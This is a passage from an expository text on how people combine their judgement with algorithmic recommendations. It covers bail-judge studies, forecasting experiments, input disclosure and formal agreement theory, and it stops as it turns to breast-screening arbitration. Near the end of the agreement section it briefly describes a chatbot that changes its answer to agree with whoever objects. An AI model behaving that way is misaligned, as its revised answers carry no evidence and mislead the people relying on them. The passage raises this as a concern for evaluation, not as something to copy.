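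Making assumptions about the missing outcomes doesn't help much. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have committed misconduct. Across these two assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. The car-parts retailer in the previous section solved the problem by ignoring its merchants' decisions in randomly chosen stores, but a court can't easily jail or free people at random for research.

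### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues used a lottery that the court was already running. About 60 judges covered the court day and night on a rota, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined who got which judge. Each judge therefore saw similar defendants, but some judges released only about 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers used these differences in three steps:

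1. They took all the defendants whose scores fell below a certain cut-off and compared how different judges had treated them. Suppose that judges who released 80% of this group saw misconduct in 12% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 13%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%. No outcomes are missing at that point, so 14% is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the whole group.
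2. They repeated this for many cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.
3. They estimated what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for the fact that some judges' results were partly luck.

The measure in the second step is simple:

effect of a judge's discretion = her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

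If a judge releases 80% of defendants and 17% of them commit misconduct, but releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a rate of 14%, her discretion adds three percentage points to the misconduct rate. Comparing the two at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, but sets a different threshold for release, will override it often and still have an effect of zero on this measure.

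Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, and the overall misconduct rate was 15.9%. The researchers also compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, which would have reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points more than the simple score.

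An estimated 69% of judges would have seen less misconduct among the defendants they released if they had chosen the same number at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a margin of error from about 40% to nearly 100%. But another pattern in the data supports the same conclusion. If strict judges had been detaining the right people, they should have seen less misconduct among the people they released, and they didn't.

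Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released to an estimated 14.7%, but more defendants would have committed misconduct overall. The judges released 83% of defendants, and about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with about 15 in 100 if everyone had been released.

The method's main weakness is that it extends a line beyond most of the data. Angelova and colleagues therefore tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming either the best or the worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the shape of the line.

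### What the better judges did differently

Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. By contrast, in a 2018 study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which Angelova and colleagues cite, managers who overrode more often made worse hires. Better judges also did not clearly differ from the others in years of experience, sex, race, political party or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this may be due to chance because so many characteristics were tested.

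The difference persisted, though. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

The two groups of judges used the information in the score in almost the same way. For example, both were less likely to release people on probation or parole than others with the same score, although the score already counts probation and parole. To see what else the judges were using, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the scored facts alone. The two groups' predicted decisions would have led to nearly the same amount of misconduct, but the better judges' actual decisions were better than predicted and the worse judges' were worse. Both groups were therefore using private information,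 but it improved only the better judges' decisions.

Some of the differences are visible in the reports:

| | Worse judges | Better judges |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone, or an address in another state (poor predictors of misconduct) | Much less likely to release | Gave these less weight |
| Warnings from the pretrial officer, or a violent charge involving an adult (good predictors) | More likely to release | Gave these more weight |
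| Conditions of release | More money bail | More supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, and orders to stay away from certain people |
| After a shocking case involving another defendant | Released fewer people | No clear change |

The last row covers hearings held soon after the judge had seen a different defendant who was arrested while on release for a very serious violent crime, such as homicide. Usually another judge had released that person, so the case contained almost no information about the next defendant. Yet release rates across all judges fell by 5.4 points over the following four shifts, and almost all of the drop occurred among the worse judges. Misconduct did not fall detectably. Non-white defendants' chances of release fell by ten points, while white defendants' chances hardly changed.

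Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to set money bail. The better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford, and the others to demographic facts, particularly race. The sample is small and people don't always know what influences them, but the answers match the court records.

These patterns leave most of the better judges' advantage unexplained. On average, they had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and adding the reports' other contents to the researchers' predictive model accounted for only about 0.1 of those points. Perhaps the better judges combined facts in ways the model missed. Or they may have been better at choosing bail conditions than at predicting behaviour. If a defendant stays out of trouble because the judge ordered addiction treatment, the judge has helped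 in a way no risk score could, but she hasn't shown that the score was wrong.

The results suggest that letting people overrule an algorithm can help or harm, depending on the person. This is a reason to give more discretion to people with a good record, but they are hard to identify. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, yet the researchers considered most individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how well a particular judge performed. The "better" group in these comparisons is loosely defined, since it includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A hospital department or a small lender would usually have fewer disputes per person to judge from. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to concentrate on the most useful facts outside the score, and giving them regular feedback about released defendants who went on to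 commit misconduct.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a less favourable result for the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets people go without paying a deposit.

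The trial had the usual problem of missing outcomes: if the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But random assignment lets researchers measure the change in needless cash bail without knowing its level. Out of every 100 arrestees, some unknown number would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond, and that number should be about the same with and without the score because cases are assigned by chance. Suppose 60 of these people get a signature bond when the judge decides alone and 63 when the judge sees the score. Then the score reduces the number who receive needless cash bail by three, whatever the total.

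Without seeing the AI's recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. Seeing it raised the judge's rate of agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how many decisions were wrong.

No group in the trial had bail decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range within which the results of doing so must lie. The range was narrow enough to show that following the score alone would have led to considerably more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear reduction in new crime. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model now several generations old, and its recommendations were too harsh in the same way.

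How bad this is depends on how much needless cash bail matters compared with releasing someone who commits a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues express this with a weight, *w*:

total harm = share of wrongful releases + *w* × share of needless cash bail

In a hypothetical 100 cases, a judge makes 15 wrongful releases and sets needless cash bail 10 times, while a stricter algorithm makes 13 wrongful releases and sets needless bail 20 times. If both errors count equally, the judge does less harm (25 against 33). If needless bail counts only a tenth as much, the algorithm does less harm (15 against 16). In the actual trial, the judge was clearly better than the score if needless cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a wrongful release. Below that, the data were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

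This study asked a different question from the one in the mid-Atlantic city, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk, so they matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including the cut-off for cash bail, which can be too strict even if the algorithm ranks people well.

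An example with ten defendants shows how both results could be true. Suppose the two with the highest scores would commit a crime if released, and the other eight would not. A judge sets cash bail for two people but gets only one of them right, so she makes two errors, one needless bail and one wrongful release. The algorithm recommends cash bail for the five with the highest scores and makes three errors, all needless bail, so the judge does better by the Wisconsin test. But if the algorithm could choose only two people, as the judge did, it would choose the right two and make no errors, so it does better by the other test.

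The studies also measured different outcomes. The main Wisconsin results counted only new crime, while the city's included missed court dates. Ben-Michael and colleagues report one result for judges' decisions as a whole, which could depend on who was on the bench if judges' skill varies as much in Dane County as it did in the city. They used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases and describe the results as an illustration of their method. Across the studies, though, giving judges a score and letting them use it as they saw fit did not reliably combine the strengths of the judges and the score.

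### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation without becoming any more convinced that it is right. Albright was able to test this in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk levels when a new law took effect in June 2011. The law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The risk formula stayed the same. Judges could still set money bail by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

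The recommendation told judges nothing new if they already knew the risk level, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. This suggests that a recommendation can influence judges in ways other than by giving them information.

Albright then compared defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 barely differ, but only those with 13 received the new recommendation. Before the law, defendants just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because more of the people just above the line had earlier felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the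 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with a score of 14.

Part of that increase might have come from judges who had ignored the risk level before the law required them to consider it. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The results suggest that they had done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, even though a judge hardly needs a score to see that they are low risk.

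Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but if the judge sets bail that a defendant can't pay, nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a judge counts the blame for a bad release as a penalty of 10 and the criticism for keeping someone in jail as a penalty of 3. The defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of staying in jail if she sets bail. The expected penalty is 2 for release and 1.5 for bail, so she sets bail. If the recommendation reduces the blame from 10 to 6, the expected penalty for release falls to 1.2, and she releases him even though her opinion of the risk hasn't changed.

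Judges' behaviour around elections is also consistent with fear of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Albright points out that fear of blame might also explain why judges released fewer people after a shocking case, although Angelova and colleagues think the judges were overreacting to a vivid event.

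The Kentucky results don't prove that blame was the reason. Judges may have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright words the conclusion more cautiously in another version of her abstract, which refers only to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". On any of these explanations, an organisation can't treat rising adherence as a sign that staff find the advice convincing. Beebe, the nurse who drew blood because she feared disciplinary action, also followed advice she thought was wrong.

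Kentucky's recommendation was also a political choice. About 90% of defendants fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had previously granted lenient bail to only 32%. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend release only for people with fewer than 4 points, rather than fewer than 14. The state could not derive the right cutoff from the score, because the cutoff depends on how much misconduct a state will accept to keep people out of jail.

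### Whether predicting misconduct is the right test

All these comparisons measure a bail decision by whether it correctly predicts misconduct, but a judge might reasonably care about other things. Detained people can lose their jobs or leave children without a parent, so she might prefer to release whichever of two equally risky defendants has more to lose. She might also care more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to treat people of different races equally. Any of these aims could make her look less skilled on the city study's measure than she really is.

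Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that judges know this. They also tested whether judges could be pursuing other aims. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the results were similar when they looked only at violent crime. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the algorithm did. But these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others had not given up accuracy for fairness. Most judges also did worse than the algorithm within every group of defendants examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge.

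This is a good answer to the claim that the worse judges were secretly pursuing fairness or public safety. It is less convincing about aims the data don't record. For instance, the researchers could not test whether judges favoured defendants with small children. They would say that such a judge was still failing at the task the law gave her. That is true, but it is a different criticism from saying that she can't predict behaviour.

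An accurate risk score can still lead to unfair results if judges follow it selectively. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research showing that judges apply recommendations inconsistently to different types of defendants, and that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of the Wisconsin study. They count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. But some people pay the bail and commit the crime anyway, and in those cases cash bail counts as correct even though it didn't prevent the crime.

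## Forecasting experiments on combining one's own estimate with an algorithm's

Many disagreements at work are about a number, such as next week's demand for a product, rather than a choice between two options, such as a bail judge's choice of release or detention. A forecaster who gets an unexpected number from an algorithm can keep her own estimate, adopt the algorithm's or settle somewhere in between. Researchers can study this choice more closely in a laboratory than in a court, because they know the true value and control what information the person and the algorithm each receive.

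### Losing confidence in an algorithm after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argue in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and that this is one reason people stay with less accurate human forecasts. In their example, a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off, but if her satnav makes the same mistake, she may be reluctant to use it again.

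Researchers tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In one study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model, along with their accuracy. A third group did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in ten further rounds. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

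The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, and most participants who knew nothing about its performance chose it. Those who had watched it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

The result seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, in which outcome feedback made people rely on an AI more. The choice participants faced may explain the difference. Ahn and colleagues let people move part of the way towards the AI's prediction for each couple, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made them accept or refuse the model for all ten rounds at once. Someone who has seen a model miss badly may refuse to let it make all ten forecasts but still be willing to treat each one as evidence. Neither team tested this explanation, but it is a reason for caution in applying the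 2015 result to staff who see recommendations one at a time.

Later studies found less aversion to algorithms than the 2015 paper might suggest. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also pointed out that the 2015 paper is about how people behave after seeing an algorithm err, although others cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 each to advice from a personal AI and from a human expert. The margin of error for the expert's weight runs from 0.37 to 0.71, so the experiment gives no sign that people preferred the expert.

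The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises several more experiments. Kormylo and colleagues (2025) found that people in a simulated financial market rejected a human expert's advice when the expert might betray them, which cut their earnings by 20%. They did not reject an algorithm's advice that carried the same monetary risk, and any initial aversion to the algorithm soon faded. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) found that people preferred human help when the experimenters described pay as a gain for good work, but became more open to AI when the experimenters described it as a loss for poor work.

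People can also ignore good advice without distrusting its source. Ben-David and colleagues (2025) studied an app that warned bank customers when they were about to overdraw their accounts. Many customers did nothing, although they had no reason to distrust the warning. More of them responded when the messages were simpler. The editors of the special issue attributed this to limited attention. A manager who sees only that staff did not follow a recommendation can't tell whether they distrusted it or didn't read it.

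### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to get people to accept an algorithm they know is imperfect. They had 288 people predict how 20 real high-school students had scored on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and everyone learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their own average error was no more than five percentiles, and $1 less for each further five. A participant whose forecasts were as accurate as the model's usually were would therefore earn $2, while one with an average error of 22 percentiles would earn $1.

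Some participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, with no changes allowed. A second group had the same choice but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with their own. People who could make changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

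In a second study, the size of the permitted change made little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, and more likely to think the algorithm superior and to choose it again. Participants seem to have wanted some control over the result and to have cared little about the amount. This also applied to human forecasts. In a supplementary study, people were more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, if they could change them.

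Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. Their remedy is to allow only small changes. This works because people then start from the model's forecast instead of ignoring it, and the limit keeps the damage small. But the model used every fact that the participants had, so a limit could prevent many bad changes at little risk of preventing a well-founded one. A planner who has information that the algorithm doesn't use may need to make a large change, which a strict limit would prevent.

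Bianchi and Brière (2024), also summarised in the special issue, studied investors whose robo-adviser, an automated investment service, alerted them when their portfolios had drifted from their targets. The investors kept full control over whether to act on the alerts, and this cost them very little compared with automatic adjustment. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people took more of an AI's investment advice, especially on riskier investments, when a human adviser was involved, although the adviser did not improve the advice. Some control or human contact can therefore make people more likely to follow advice, even when it doesn't make the advice more accurate.

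### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Once people can adjust a forecast freely, the question is how they decide on the size of the adjustment. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to take a fixed average:

final forecast = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to her own estimate. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the term "naive advice weighting" for the habit of keeping *w* the same whether or not the person knows something the algorithm does not.

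Suppose a planner's *w* is 0.5 and the algorithm forecasts demand of 100 for each of two days. For one day, she knows of a nearby festival that the algorithm has not taken into account. For the other, she has no extra information, only a feeling that demand will be high.

| | Festival | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own estimate | 160 | 130 |
| Her final forecast | 130 | 115 |
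| Actual demand | 160 | 100 |
| Error | 30 too low | 15 too high |

She follows the algorithm too closely for the festival, when she knows better, and not closely enough on the ordinary day. With a weight of *w* on her own estimate, her forecast is 60 × (1 − *w*) too low for the festival and 30 × *w* too high on the ordinary day, so changing the fixed weight to reduce one error increases the other. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the weight with the smallest average squared error is 0.8, which leaves errors of 12 and 24. If only one day in ten has a festival, the best fixed weight drops to about 0.31, and her festival forecast is then 42 too low. Under a rule that let her change the algorithm's forecast by no more than ten, she would be 50 too low for the festival and 10 too high on the ordinary day.

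Averaging two estimates is reasonable when both are about equally good every time. If two people independently guess the weight of a parcel, and one is 20 grams too high while the other is 10 grams too low, the average is only 5 grams too high. But the planner's guess is sometimes excellent and sometimes worthless, and she can tell which because she knows whether she has heard of a festival.

In the first of three experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants were biased towards giving the algorithm's predictions a fixed weight, which raised their prediction error by 20–61%. They relied on the algorithm too much when their private information was valuable and too little when it was not.

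An average reliance figure can't show this pattern. The weights of 0.55 and 0.65 in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* could come from people who sensibly varied their reliance from case to case, or from people who always moved a bit more than halfway. The pattern also means that a campaign to make staff trust an algorithm more, or less, is the wrong remedy for someone like the planner. If her manager persuades her to lower *w* from 0.5 to 0.2, her error on the ordinary day falls from 15 to 6, but her error for the festival grows from 30 to 48.

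In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they lacked confidence in the AI. If the same is true of the planner, she thinks her feeling about the ordinary day is better evidence than it is, and telling her how accurate the algorithm is would not directly correct that.

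Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that it is best to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. Organisations should be careful about copying this where staff have private information. The demand algorithm could be very confident in its forecast of 100 because nothing in its data points to a festival, and automation would then remove the planner from the case where she was most useful.

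### Telling people what information the algorithm used

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' second experiment, input disclosure, which they call feature transparency, reduced participants' prediction error by 25%. The disclosure helped even though the algorithm remained a black box, because participants became better at judging when and how far to depart from its predictions.

A planner who has a list of the algorithm's inputs can tell which of her own reasons the forecast may already reflect, even if she doesn't know the formula. Suppose the list contains past sales, price and the day of the week. The festival isn't on it, so the forecast can't reflect it, and she has a good reason to raise the forecast. Her feeling about the ordinary day comes from last week's strong sales, which are on the list, so she should probably leave that forecast alone.

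The third experiment tried to stop participants from averaging at all. Balakrishnan and colleagues designed an intervention to make people base the size of any departure from the algorithm's forecast only on their private information, and prediction error fell by 34%. With this method, the planner would ask herself how much the festival adds, answer 60, and forecast 160. On the ordinary day she would have nothing to add and forecast 100. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed much the same question in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, where the algorithm then uses the answer as an input. The 25% and 34% figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the second method improves on the first.

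Disclosing an algorithm's inputs also avoids the trouble that readable formulas caused at Tapestry and in the imaginary bread shop, because a list of inputs gives people no calculation to dispute. It directs their attention to relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, which are the only reason for an override that Meehl's broken-leg case supports.

However, a list of inputs shows what kinds of information the algorithm had, but not whether it used them well. An input can also carry information about something that isn't on the list. If the festival takes place on the same weekend every year, the algorithm may have learned part of its effect from past sales. The forecast of 100 might then already include 20 for the festival, and a planner who adds the full 60 would count those 20 twice. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading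 of the same X-ray.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person with private information receives an AI's recommendation but may combine the two imperfectly. Whether the AI helps in the model depends on two main factors, one of which is the value of the information it adds to what the person already has.

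Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested a task with 20 products and participants who had time to think. Hospital software may draw on hundreds of entries in a patient's record. A nurse with two minutes can't search them all for the one fact that worries her, so she would need a way to look it up directly.

### Splitting the AI's advice by type of data

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants what the AI concluded from each type of data, rather than a list of its inputs. Participants saw 16 car listings and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the overall answer. Depending on their group, participants also saw the two separate answers, written explanations, or both.

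| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Overrode the AI when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and split advice | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and split advice with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance (last column) rises by 5.1 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, but participants did not get better at catching the AI's mistakes. Those who saw the fullest display followed correct advice about ten points more often than those who saw only the overall advice, and followed wrong advice about eight points more often. The result was a net gain because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display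 would lower their accuracy.

All four groups would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had always followed the AI. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes.

Most of the reliable evidence for an improvement concerns the explanations, which raised the share of correct decisions by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Splitting the advice raised it by 2.2 points, too small a difference for an experiment of this size to confirm. Splitting changed behaviour only for the cars on which the two separate answers agreed. Participants who could see this agreement followed right advice more often (80% of the time, compared with 71%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25%, compared with 37.5%).

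The two separate answers came from the same language model, so they could well share a mistake. They also gave participants no new information about the car. Mishra and colleagues suggest that information about a system's reasoning is less useful than information that lets people confirm or reject its answer. The planner's list of inputs is a borderline case because it also describes the system, but she can combine it with a fact of her own. The used-car buyers had the same photographs and specifications as the AI, and most had no other fact to check its answer against, but those who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often.

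The experiment does not show whether people could learn to treat conflicts between the two answers as a warning, because these conflicts did not predict errors and participants did not find out which of their decisions were correct.

### Reaching agreement without giving reasons

In all these experiments, the algorithm gives its forecast and the person then makes the final one. Theoretical work that began in the 1970s shows that, under strong assumptions, the two would come to agree if they could keep exchanging estimates, even if neither gave a reason.

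In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities, learn different things, and reason perfectly. He proved that if their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how two such people could reach agreement. They take turns announcing their estimates, and each revises after hearing the other. If the number of possible situations is finite, they agree after a finite number of turns.

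An example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, shows how an estimate can convey information even when no reason is given. Anna knows only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Ben knows only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each knows how the other's groups divide the states. They want to estimate the probability that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1.

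Anna knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3. One of these three would make the event true, so her estimate is 1/3. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, two of which would make the event true, so his is 1/2. They then take turns:

| Turn | Estimate | States it rules out for anyone listening | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| 2 | Ben: 1/2 | 5 and 6, because he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
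| 3 | Anna: 1/3 | 4, because she would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| 4 | Ben: 1/3 | None | 1–3 |

Anna's second answer changes Ben's mind, even though it is the same as her first. If the state had been 4, she would have started with the group {4,5,6}. Ben's answer of 1/2 would then have let her rule out 5 and 6 and become certain of the event. Because she stays at 1/3, Ben can rule out state 4, and he lowers his estimate to 1/3 as well.

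In this example, Anna and Ben end up with the estimate they would have reached by telling each other everything, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose instead that Anna has seen one coin toss and Ben another, and they want the probability that the two coins match. Each says 1/2 whatever their coin shows, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although they would have known the answer if they had told each other what they saw. Agreement also doesn't make an estimate true. In the earlier example, Anna and Ben settle on a one-in-three chance of an event that did not happen, which is reasonable given what they know.

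In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages such an exchange can require. For two people to bring their estimates within *ε* of each other with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, they need at most about 1 / (*δε*²) messages. Getting within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability would therefore take at most about 1 / (0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000, messages. A tolerance of 0.2 reduces this to 250. The limit does not depend on how much information the two people have, and the exchange can be far shorter, as it was for Anna and Ben.

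The limit follows from how the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all the states that might have been true, changes with each message. Each new message raises this average by the average squared gap between the last two estimates. The average can't exceed 1, because probabilities can't. As long as there is at least a *δ* chance of a gap wider than *ε*, each message raises the average by at least *δε*², which can happen at most 1 / (*δε*²) times. In the nine-state example, the average rises from 0.074 to 0.111 to 0.148, then stops rising because Anna and Ben agree.

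Perfect reasoning from shared starting probabilities is a demanding requirement for a person or a machine. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, 2024) replaces it with a weaker one, that each party be calibrated during the conversation. Roughly, over the many occasions when the person says 40% and the model then says 70%, the event should occur about 70% of the time. The same must hold for the person's answers to the model.

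In Collina and colleagues' protocol, the model makes a prediction, and the person either agrees or replies with her own estimate. The model then revises its prediction, and they continue until their estimates are close enough. In another version, the person only names the action she would take, without stating a probability. The researchers prove that the person and the model reach agreement about as fast as in Aaronson's result, and that the final predictions can be more accurate than either party's own. They also show how to convert an ordinary machine-learning model into one that can take part.

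An organisation can check an employee's calibration against records, but nobody can check whether their reasoning is perfect. The planner who gives the algorithm's forecast a fixed weight would fail the calibration check, because on festival days the algorithm forecasts 100, she forecasts 130, and demand turns out to be 160.

### Tools that answer only once

Most of the tools in the earlier sections give one answer and don't revise it after the user responds. If a risk score took Anna's place, it would give 1/3, Ben would think 1/2, and the exchange would end. The score would show him only that the state is not 7, 8 or 9, which he already knew. Anna's second answer would have changed his mind, but the tool doesn't give a second answer. If instead the tool had Ben's information and Anna were the user, one answer would be enough. She would see 1/2, stay at 1/3, and have the best estimate available.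 But a user who doesn't know what information the tool has can't tell which of these situations she is in.

Anna's repeated 1/3 on her second turn was evidence only because she had heard Ben and would have answered differently in state 4. A forecasting tool that has not received the planner's estimate will produce 100 again whatever the planner knows, so she should not change her forecast when it does. If she averages her forecast with the tool's each time she looks, her festival forecast falls from 160 to 130, then to 115, and then to 107.5, gradually losing her private information.

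The theory also assumes that each party knows what the other could have learned. Ben could interpret Anna's answers because he knew how her groups divided the states. At Urbanside, the radiologists didn't know whether the bone-age tool took the wrist into account, so they couldn't work out what its disagreement implied. Input disclosure supplies part of this knowledge, which may be one reason it helped in the demand experiment.

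The assumption that people and algorithms share starting probabilities is also doubtful. A model trained on one hospital's patients may start from a different rate of disease than a doctor at another hospital, so the two could disagree even if they had the same information about a patient. People may also have reasons not to give their honest estimate. The car-parts managers who cut orders for independent shops may have expected the parts to sell. If so, an algorithm that treated the smaller orders as evidence of weak demand would have been wrong.

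Some existing arrangements allow a little more exchange. When a merchant corrects a demand forecast before an algorithm sets the stock level, the algorithm recalculates using her information. A chatbot can continue for as many turns as the user likes, but its second answer is useful only if it depends on what the user's reply implies about the case. If the chatbot changes its answer to agree with anyone who objects, the new answer provides no more evidence than the fixed forecast of 100. To find out whether its revisions deserve any weight, an organisation would have to record the user's and the chatbot's estimates at every turn, along with the eventual outcome.

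## Breast screening programmes that send disagreements to another reader

An organisation can refer a disagreement with an AI to someone else, even when the AI answers only once and gives no reason. Breast screening programmes in Europe have long handled disagreements between people this way. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they differ, a third reader or a panel reviews it and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

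Programmes differ in which cases they review again and who reviews them. In Germany, if either radiologist finds a case suspicious, the two discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. In Denmark, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the most experienced screening radiologist decides, knowing what the first two concluded. Some British centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others review every case that at least one reader wants to recall.

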